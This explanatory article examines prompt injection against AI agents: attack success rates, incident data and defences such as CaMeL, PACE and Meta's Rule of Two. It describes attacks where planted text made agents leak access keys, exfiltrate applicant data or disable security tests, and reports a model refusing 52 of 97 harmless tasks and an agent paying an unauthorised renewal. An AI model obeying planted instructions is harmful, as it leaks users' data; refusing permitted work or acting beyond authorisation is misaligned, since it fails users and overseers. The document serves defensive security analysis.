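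The probes cut the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios attackers eventually broke fell only from 38 to 36. The probes would stop most attackers who try once, but they made little difference to whether an attacker with 200 tries succeeded.

In this test of Fable 5.1, the classifier sent about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were among them. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. That is a good sign for the newer model, but if the most effective attacks also looked the most like hacking, the classifier would have sent them to Opus 4.8.

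Anthropic considers the stronger attacker unrealistically powerful because it trained on the test scenarios. That is a fair reason not to treat 56.87% as the risk to a typical programmer. But a criminal group that studies one popular coding agent and can run its own copy would have a similar advantage, at least until the developer changes the product.

### Attacks in real use

None of these percentages is a company's chance of suffering a breach, as TechRepublic notes about OpenAI's figures. That chance also depends on how often agents encounter hostile text, for which the evidence is much weaker.

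The most widely quoted figures come from Check Point, a company that sells security products. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites Check Point's July report, which says that detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of all prompts the company observed. Check Point's customers may not be typical, and the article does not explain what the company counts as a detection. In most security products, a detection means only that a filter found something suspicious, not that an attacker wrote the text, a model followed it, or anyone lost anything.

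When real attacks are rare, false alarms can make up most of such a count. For example, if 1,000 of a million prompts are hostile, a filter that catches 90% of the hostile ones but also flags 0.9% of the harmless ones would raise 900 correct alarms and about 9,000 false ones. It would flag about 1% of all prompts, although only 0.1% are attacks. These numbers are invented, and Check Point's filter may be far better.

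A constant share of false alarms could not explain the fivefold rise in detections between March and May. Attackers may have become more active, Check Point may have improved its filter, or its customers may have started using more agents, which read more outside text and give the filter more to inspect. A count of detections therefore can't establish SmarterArticles' conclusion that prompt injection "has become an industry".

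There is stronger evidence that people plant text for AI systems to read, including the 31 companies whose prompts Microsoft found in email traffic. A search of public web pages could likewise show how many contain hidden instructions, but not what effect the instructions have, which depends on whether agents visit those pages. A single popular page could affect thousands of users.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools for attacking AI agents this way. The existence of these tools suggests that some criminals expect to profit from the method, but it doesn't establish that the tools work or how many people use them.

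Researchers have shown that attacks can work on live systems, but that doesn't show that criminals use them. SmarterArticles describes a demonstration by Rein Daelman of Aikido Security, which sells security software. Daelman hid instructions in a problem report filed with the public project for Gemini CLI, Google's coding assistant. An AI agent that handled the project's reports followed the instructions and leaked access keys for several services. Google fixed the flaw within four days.

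Some reports of "AI attacks" describe criminals using AI against ordinary targets, which is a separate problem. SmarterArticles mentions VoidLink, an 88,000-line program for controlling hacked computers that one developer wrote with AI in under a week. VoidLink indicates what attackers can build, but not how often agents follow planted text. Even the Binance theft, in which the attackers used an internal AI tool, is not a confirmed case of prompt injection.

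Headlines can also present an assessment as an attack result. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) claims in its subtitle that only 11% of agents "survive" a single hostile document. The study behind it, the AI Risk Quadrant, scored 100 agents on how exposed they are, how much damage they could do and what defences they have. The 11% are agents with both high exposure and strong defences. The figure is not the share that resisted an attack, and it leaves out agents that are safer because they have little exposure.

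Cross cites an estimate from IBM, which sells security products, that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. The estimate doesn't measure how often these breaches happen. Companies may also be more likely to investigate and report serious breaches than minor ones, which would raise the average.

### Two readings of the trend

Developers appear to be gaining ground. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, Fable 5.1 had cut the attack success rate within 15 attempts from 6.5% to 1.0%. OpenAI cut its rate from 27.0% to 8.5% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. These are large improvements in a few months, and they mean that an attacker who copies a known method and tries it a few times will now usually fail against the most resistant models.

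The other reading is based on attackers who keep trying. The stronger version of Shade broke at least 36 of the 40 coding scenarios with every model, and at least 35 even with probes on. Meanwhile, developers are giving agents more to read and more power to act. The number of successful attacks could therefore grow even if each hostile text is less likely to succeed.

Both can be true because they concern different quantities. The expected number of successful attacks is

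**items read × share that are hostile × success rate per hostile item**

Better models lower the success rate, while wider use increases how much agents read and more active attackers raise the share of that material that is hostile. If the hostile share rose fivefold, as Check Point's detections did, and the success rate fell 18-fold, as it did on OpenAI's internal test, the number of successful attacks would still fall unless agents read more than 3.6 times as much as before. If the success rate fell only 3.5-fold, as estimated from Gray Swan's benchmark, the rise in the hostile share alone would outweigh the improvement. These figures come from different systems and shouldn't be combined into a forecast, but they show how much the result depends on which measure of robustness is right.

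The system cards support the first reading on known attacks and the second on persistent ones. They can't settle whether users are becoming safer overall. For that, researchers would need better data on all three terms:

- **Success rates at a fixed cost.** Testers could give a fresh team the same money and time to attack each new model and product, then report how much it spent before the first success. A rising cost would be better evidence of progress than a falling rate on stored attacks.
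- **Counts from real use, with a denominator.** Companies that run agents could publish how many outside items the agents read, how many contained planted instructions and how often an agent followed them. People would have to check a random sample that included items the filters had passed, since otherwise nobody would know how many attacks the filters missed.
- **Confirmed incidents.** A shared definition would separate text that someone planted, an agent that obeyed it and harm that followed. Investigators would also need to record whether the attack depended on the model or on a conventional flaw in the software around it.

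Anthropic already runs probes across many of its products, so it has part of the second set of data. If confirmed takeovers per million tasks fell while agents gained more access, that would strongly support the optimistic reading for the average task. Total takeovers could still rise if people gave agents enough additional work.

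## What reduces the exposure, and at what cost?

Developers can protect an agent from hostile text in three ways: make the model less likely to follow it, remove an ability that the attack needs, or limit the damage when an attack succeeds. In the first section, the mail assistant's entry points had a total weight of 9.33. Better training would lower the share of attacks that succeed but leave that total unchanged. Removing the assistant's tool for sending mail would cut the total to 2.33, but it could no longer answer anyone. Allowing it to write only to people in the user's address book might halve the damage potential, bringing the total to 4.67, and many users would hardly notice.

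### Making the model resist

Training, filters and labels that mark outside text are easy to add because the agent keeps all its abilities. But they all rely on a model's judgement, and an attacker can keep searching for a text that gets past it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that 99% is a failing grade in security, since attackers will look for the remaining 1%. That is true of a persistent attacker, but a filter that stops 99% of attempts still prevents most of the harm from someone who sends the same text to many people and moves on.

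Resistance to attack can also lead a model to refuse harmless tasks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, report that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 such tasks on safety grounds. They suspect that the tasks resembled a well-known security test, in which case the model would refuse less in ordinary work. The count is also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that Fable 5 completed 69.1% of these tasks without extra protection.

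### Removing an ability

Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, an unsupervised agent may combine at most two of untrustworthy input, sensitive access and the power to change things or communicate externally. Meta applies it to an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger. The developer has three options:

- Let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, so the spam never enters its context.
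- Keep sensitive data away from it, for example by running it in a test environment.
- Let it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

The first option would not work for a sales inbox, where the important messages come from strangers, and the second excludes most people's real mail. The third remains the most useful, but how well it protects the user may depend on how carefully someone reads the drafts.

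An agent can also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. In Meta's example, it browses the web first, then loses its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Text planted on a web page would still be in the context but could no longer make the agent send anything out. The agent would also have to lose the ability to change internal records, or the planted text could still make it destroy those records.

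The rule blocks the path an attack needs without relying on the model to recognise the attack. But Meta reports no measurements of it, and it applies to one session at a time, so an attack can get around it by poisoning memory that carries over to the next session.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Some tasks need all three properties. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, lets an agent keep them but restricts how outside text can influence its actions. Willison traces an example through the system in which the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

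1. A "privileged" model reads the request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the latest email, extract Bob's address, send a reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email. The program accepts only an email address as its answer.
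4. The interpreter gives the address the same tag as the email it came from.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the rule for the sending tool. If the user's rules already trust the address, the message goes out. Otherwise the assistant asks the user.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the privileged model never receives it, and the program has no step for forwarding. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it can only output an address. The attacker can at most supply a false address, which the last check is meant to catch.

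Willison had proposed the split between two models in 2023, without the tags. Debenedetti and colleagues showed why the split alone is not enough. If the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, planted text can replace Bob's address with the attacker's, and the assistant will send the document to the attacker while following its plan exactly.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a similar case, in which an assistant answers an email with help from private notes. Planted text can make the quarantined model quote the notes in the reply. Tags prevent this by marking anything the model derives from the notes as private, so the interpreter refuses to send it. This protection holds however the quarantined model behaves, but it would also block a legitimate reply that drew on the notes. The details of refused requests must also be hidden from the attacker, because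 they can reveal what the notes contain.

### What CaMeL costs

*PACE* makes the most direct comparison by running CaMeL and its own defence on AgentDojo, the standard 97-task test. The attack figures are for the most successful type of attack in each case.

| Model | Defence | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | None | 62.6% | 48.0% |
| | CaMeL | 35.1% | 0.3% |
| | PACE | 59.7% | 0.0% |
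| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | 75.7% | 99.8% |
| | CaMeL | 60.0% | 28.1% |
| | PACE | 75.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | None | 73.8% | 100% |
| | CaMeL | 57.0% | 36.1% |
| | PACE | 72.1% | 8.1% |

CaMeL reduced task completion by 16 to 27 percentage points. Other tests give quite different results. *SecureClaw* (2026) found that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 tasks (30%). *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a completion rate of 67%.

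The attack rates of 28% and 36% are surprising for a design in which outside text cannot add steps to the plan. They may reflect how the tests were set up, or attacks that changed the data in a legitimate step. *PACE* and *SecureClaw* both compared CaMeL with their own competing systems, so neither is an independent test of it.

CaMeL fails some tasks partly because the privileged model has to write a program for data it hasn't seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output format before the model could do this reasonably well. Some tasks also can't be planned in advance. If a programmer asks an agent to follow the steps in a bug report, the right actions depend on a stranger's text, and CaMeL prevents such text from influencing what the agent does.

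More capable models lose less performance under this kind of defense. On a test of industrial maintenance work by groups of agents, CaMeL lowered scores by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

The second model also takes time. Tallam and Miller estimate that checking ten emails could add more than ten seconds, which is too slow for a live support chat. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than lightweight defences. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a version of CaMeL for agents that work through a computer's screen used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. An extra check that compared several views of the screen raised this to 6.57 times, and an attack using altered pixels still got through.

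Someone also has to write and maintain a rule for every tool, and a large company may have hundreds of tools. Each rule covers a single tool call. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) gives the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or passed on before the agent finishes, which is hard to express as a rule about one call. The paper's extension checks the whole program before any tool runs and returns errors to the planner for repair, although it may reject some safe plans.

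### What gets past CaMeL

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it would not stop attacks through the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found. It also does not stop planted text from making a summary false.

Outside data can still determine which of the planned steps the program takes. If a plan includes closing any cookie notice that appears, the program can mistake an advertisement for one and click it. Tallam and Miller add that a program's behaviour can leak a secret. For example, if it requests a harmless web page once for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can count the requests learns the number.

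CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave three agents this protection, without rules for individual tools, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, which contained planted text. The coordinating agent had its quarantined model summarise them, then put the summary into its instruction to a third agent responsible for sending messages. Although every agent followed its own plan, the third treated the whole instruction, including the summarised data, as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

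The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data separately between agents. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% with separate channels. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence, but the test used stored attacks, so it provides little evidence about an attacker who adapts.

### PACE: checking each action before it happens

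In PACE, from October 2026, the agent reads and acts as usual, and the surrounding software checks each tool call just before it runs. This approach doesn't need a plan in advance.

One check uses a record of where the values in the call came from. If untrusted or secret material could flow into an unsafe action, the check breaks that connection if it can, usually by blocking the call. The other check compares the call's effects with a permission that the software derives only from the user's request. This permission can limit the purpose, recipient, budget and time. If the user asked for a message to Bob and planted text adds a second recipient, the permission does not cover that recipient, and nothing the model writes can widen the permission.

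The researchers tested PACE with three models on eight sets of attacks, in 79 comparisons. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62, tied for lowest in 14 and did worse than a rival in three. Over the full tests, it reduced task completion by less than three percentage points. An automated attacker that adapted to the defence succeeded in 21 of 30 cases without PACE and in none with it. With only 30 cases, the attacker's true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11%.

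A smaller experiment with one model shows where the cost arises. The table gives its AgentDojo results.

| Checks in use | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Origin of the data only | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| User's permission only | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| Full system | 0.0% | 67.2% |

Blocking every suspicious flow of data made the agent nearly useless. Checking the user's permission stopped the same attacks and left the agent much more useful, because a call may use a stranger's data and still be what the user asked for. But the full system still lost almost ten percentage points on these tasks, and on another set it cut completion from 66.7% to 33.3%. The loss of less than three points therefore does not hold for every mix of tasks.

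PACE's mathematical guarantees apply to a stricter version than the one tested. The tested version can restore a call that the first check blocked if the second check approves it. Neither version reliably catches a secret that the model has paraphrased or translated, or an effect that a tool does not declare. One set of attacks still succeeded 30.8% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna.

### Limits around the agent

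Conventional security measures assume that an attack may succeed and restrict what it can reach.

| Measure | What it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Access to files and keys outside it | Misuse of anything permitted inside it |
| Network limits | Connections to unapproved addresses | Leaks through approved services |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Access beyond the task, and later use of stolen keys | Harmful actions within the task's permissions |
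| Fixed tool descriptions | Changes after approval | Text that was hostile from the start, and changes to a remote tool's code |
| Human confirmation | Actions that the person recognises as wrong | Harmful requests that look routine |

A sandbox works well against malware but not against misuse of the permissions an agent has. Tallam and Miller point out that if the sandbox allows email, planted text can still make the agent email private data in a plausible message. Network limits have a similar weakness. The EchoLeak attack sent data out through a service that Microsoft's rules permitted. Tighter limits also block legitimate work, such as downloading a package from a new site.

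OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends giving each task its own token, which the agent's software exchanges for a short-lived credential for a particular system. It also recommends keeping credentials out of the model's context. A stolen credential soon expires and opens only one system. The deployment token in the Binance theft, by contrast, gave the attackers access to much more than the computer they found it on.

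Permissions rarely match a task exactly. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, so it could pay for a renewal, although nobody authorised it to enter a new contract. A stricter permission would prevent this, but someone would have to define the task more precisely and handle the exceptions.

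Several limits can work together, as in OpenAI's example of a coding agent that is asked to fix a small bug but reads planted instructions to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. The project's rules block both changes, and the agent can propose code but not add it to the product. The attacker can still waste the agent's time or get it to propose something harmful, which a reviewer then has to catch.

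Pinning a tool description to a fixed version, as Invariant Labs recommends, does not make the approved text safe. *PACE* gives the example of two email skills with identical code, one with instructions to use a standard message and the other with instructions to include a password. If a review cannot distinguish them, a skill's actions still need to be checked after approval. Pinning also requires regular work, because a fixed version misses security fixes until someone reviews and installs an update.

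### Why confirmation is a weak last line

People often approve requests without judging them. In the Anthropic study described earlier, most of the paid testers let a clearly dangerous command through. The study doesn't show whether they did so out of habit, misplaced trust or lack of interest in a test, but any of these would weaken the safeguard. Willison notes that tiredness can lead even experts to make mistakes, as when the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

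One remedy is to ask people for approval less often. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) compared agents that followed a blanket approval policy with agents that tracked where their data came from and asked only when a tool call broke a rule. Tracking reduced requests by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 without changing the share of tasks completed. These figures count requests in benchmark tests, so they do not show whether people would read the remaining ones more carefully.

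Tallam and Miller propose three levels of checks on an agent's actions. The agent could read public or internally open information after a basic check, but it would need a light confirmation before using untrusted data to change the user's own files, and strong approval to make payments or send email. This would save people's attention for the actions that are hardest to reverse.

The timing of the approval request also matters. OpenAI notes that approval before an agent sends a message does not undo the agent's earlier reading of sensitive records. Those records may still leak by another permitted route, even if a person refuses the message.

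### How much of this has anyone tested?

The broadest count comes from a November 2026 review. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) screened 186 papers, advisories and incident reports that had appeared by July 2026 and kept 98. It identified 284 distinct attacks in these and sorted each into one of eight classes by how it works.

| Class | Attacks | Sources |
|---|---|---|
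| Tools, MCP and the agent's actions | 70 | 21 |
| Prompt injection and hijacked actions | 57 | 38 |
| Skills and software supply chains | 51 | 17 |
| Poisoned memory and document collections | 34 | 21 |
| Computer-use and coding agents | 24 | 10 |
| Backdoors that a trigger activates | 19 | 14 |
| Attacks between agents | 18 | 12 |
| Manipulated goals and plans | 11 | 4 |

A source can appear in several rows. The counts show what researchers have written about, not how often attacks happen or how much harm they do. Tools have the most entries partly because researchers have described many variations, and one paper can contribute several.

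The review also found 452 safeguards and 660 cases in which a source linked a particular safeguard to a particular attack. Researchers had tested only 278 of these pairings (42.1%). Truong-Le and colleagues rated the results as follows:

| Result | Pairings |
|---|---|
| Strong: little attack success remained under the test conditions | 32 |
| Partial: a useful reduction with important gaps | 107 |
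| Limited: weak, indirect or easily broken protection | 139 |
| Not tested | 382 |

Fewer than 5% of the safeguard-attack pairs therefore have evidence of strong protection. Some of the other 382 may also work well, since a missing test doesn't show that a safeguard fails. A strong rating also guarantees little against a new attacker. Several defences with excellent early results later failed against attackers who adapted to them, as described in the previous section.

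The research also focuses more on preventing and detecting attacks than on recovering from them. Of the 452 safeguards, 247 aim to prevent an attack, 141 to detect one and 48 to contain the damage. Only 14 repair what an attack has changed, and two support the wider recovery, for example by investigating the incident or warning others.

This gap matters most for stored memory, where copies of a planted text can remain after the original is gone. A team could restore the memory from before the attack, but the agent would lose everything it had legitimately learned since. To remove only the affected records, the team would need to know which source each memory came from. It might also have to replace credentials and check other agents that received messages.

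The totals are uncertain. Two researchers coded the sources independently and found 367 different attacks, but only 164 appeared on both of their lists before they reconciled them. They agreed on the class of 79% of the shared attacks with complete records, but agreed on where a safeguard takes effect in only 41% of comparable cases. Only 16 of the 452 safeguards deal with repair and recovery, a shortage so large that a different coding would probably still show it.

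Testing safeguards one at a time can also miss failures in how they combine. *Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 247 papers, concludes that current defences are useful components but work poorly together. The job-applicant attack on three CaMeL agents is an example of such a failure.

### What official guidance asks

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised limiting what a deceived model can do. On 1 May 2026, it released broader guidance jointly with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States (CISA, 2026).

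The joint guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) recommends that organisations work out in advance what could go wrong, assess how it would affect their operations, and keep monitoring their agents. It also suggests considering other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes. The law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, adds that organisations should build in security controls from the start and begin with lower-risk tasks.

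The US standards institute NIST has been less specific. In January 2026 it invited public comments through its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that commenters broadly agreed that established security practices still apply but need adapting to agents. Commenters also wanted the government to provide practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. The summary does not set requirements.

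The agencies' advice to start small fits the evidence well because it does not assume that any one defence works. It is less useful to an organisation that has already decided to give an agent access to payments or customer records and must choose between designs.

### When is the protection worth the lost work?

Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes designs by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks in return for better security. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the agent does and who might attack it.

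As a rough guide, a defence is worth its cost in lost tasks if

**h × (a₀ − a₁) × L > (u₀ − u₁) × v**

Here h is the share of tasks in which the agent meets hostile text, a₀ and a₁ are the attack success rates without and with the defence, and L is the loss from a successful attack. The terms u₀ and u₁ are the shares of tasks completed without and with the defence, and v is the value of a completed task.

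Suppose, for illustration, that the agent meets hostile text in one task in 10,000. Given the DeepSeek results above, CaMeL would be worthwhile if the damage from a successful attack exceeded about 2,200 times the value of a task. For PACE, the threshold would be about 45 times, because it caused so few tasks to fail in that test.

The threshold depends heavily on the attacker. Suppose CaMeL stops every attack, with an average drop in task completion of 13.4 percentage points for the two strongest models. If attacks would otherwise succeed 1.5% of the time, as they did against Fable 5 in the test with several agents, the loss from a successful attack would have to exceed about 89,000 tasks to justify the design. If they would succeed 57% of the time, as Anthropic's stronger attacker did against Fable 5.1, the threshold falls to about 2,400. These rates come from different tests, so the results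 are only illustrations, but they show that better resistance to common attacks weakens the case for a restrictive design, while a capable and persistent attacker restores it.

An agent that pays suppliers could lose as much in one transfer as thousands of news summaries are worth, while an assistant that only summarises news is unlikely to cause a loss that large. A company could therefore protect the two differently. It could let a lightly protected agent read and summarise, and give the power to pay to a separate agent with a fixed plan, narrow credentials and human approval for new recipients. The summaries would have to reach the paying agent as data, never as part of its instructions. Otherwise, planted text could pass from one agent to the other, as it did in the job-applicant test.
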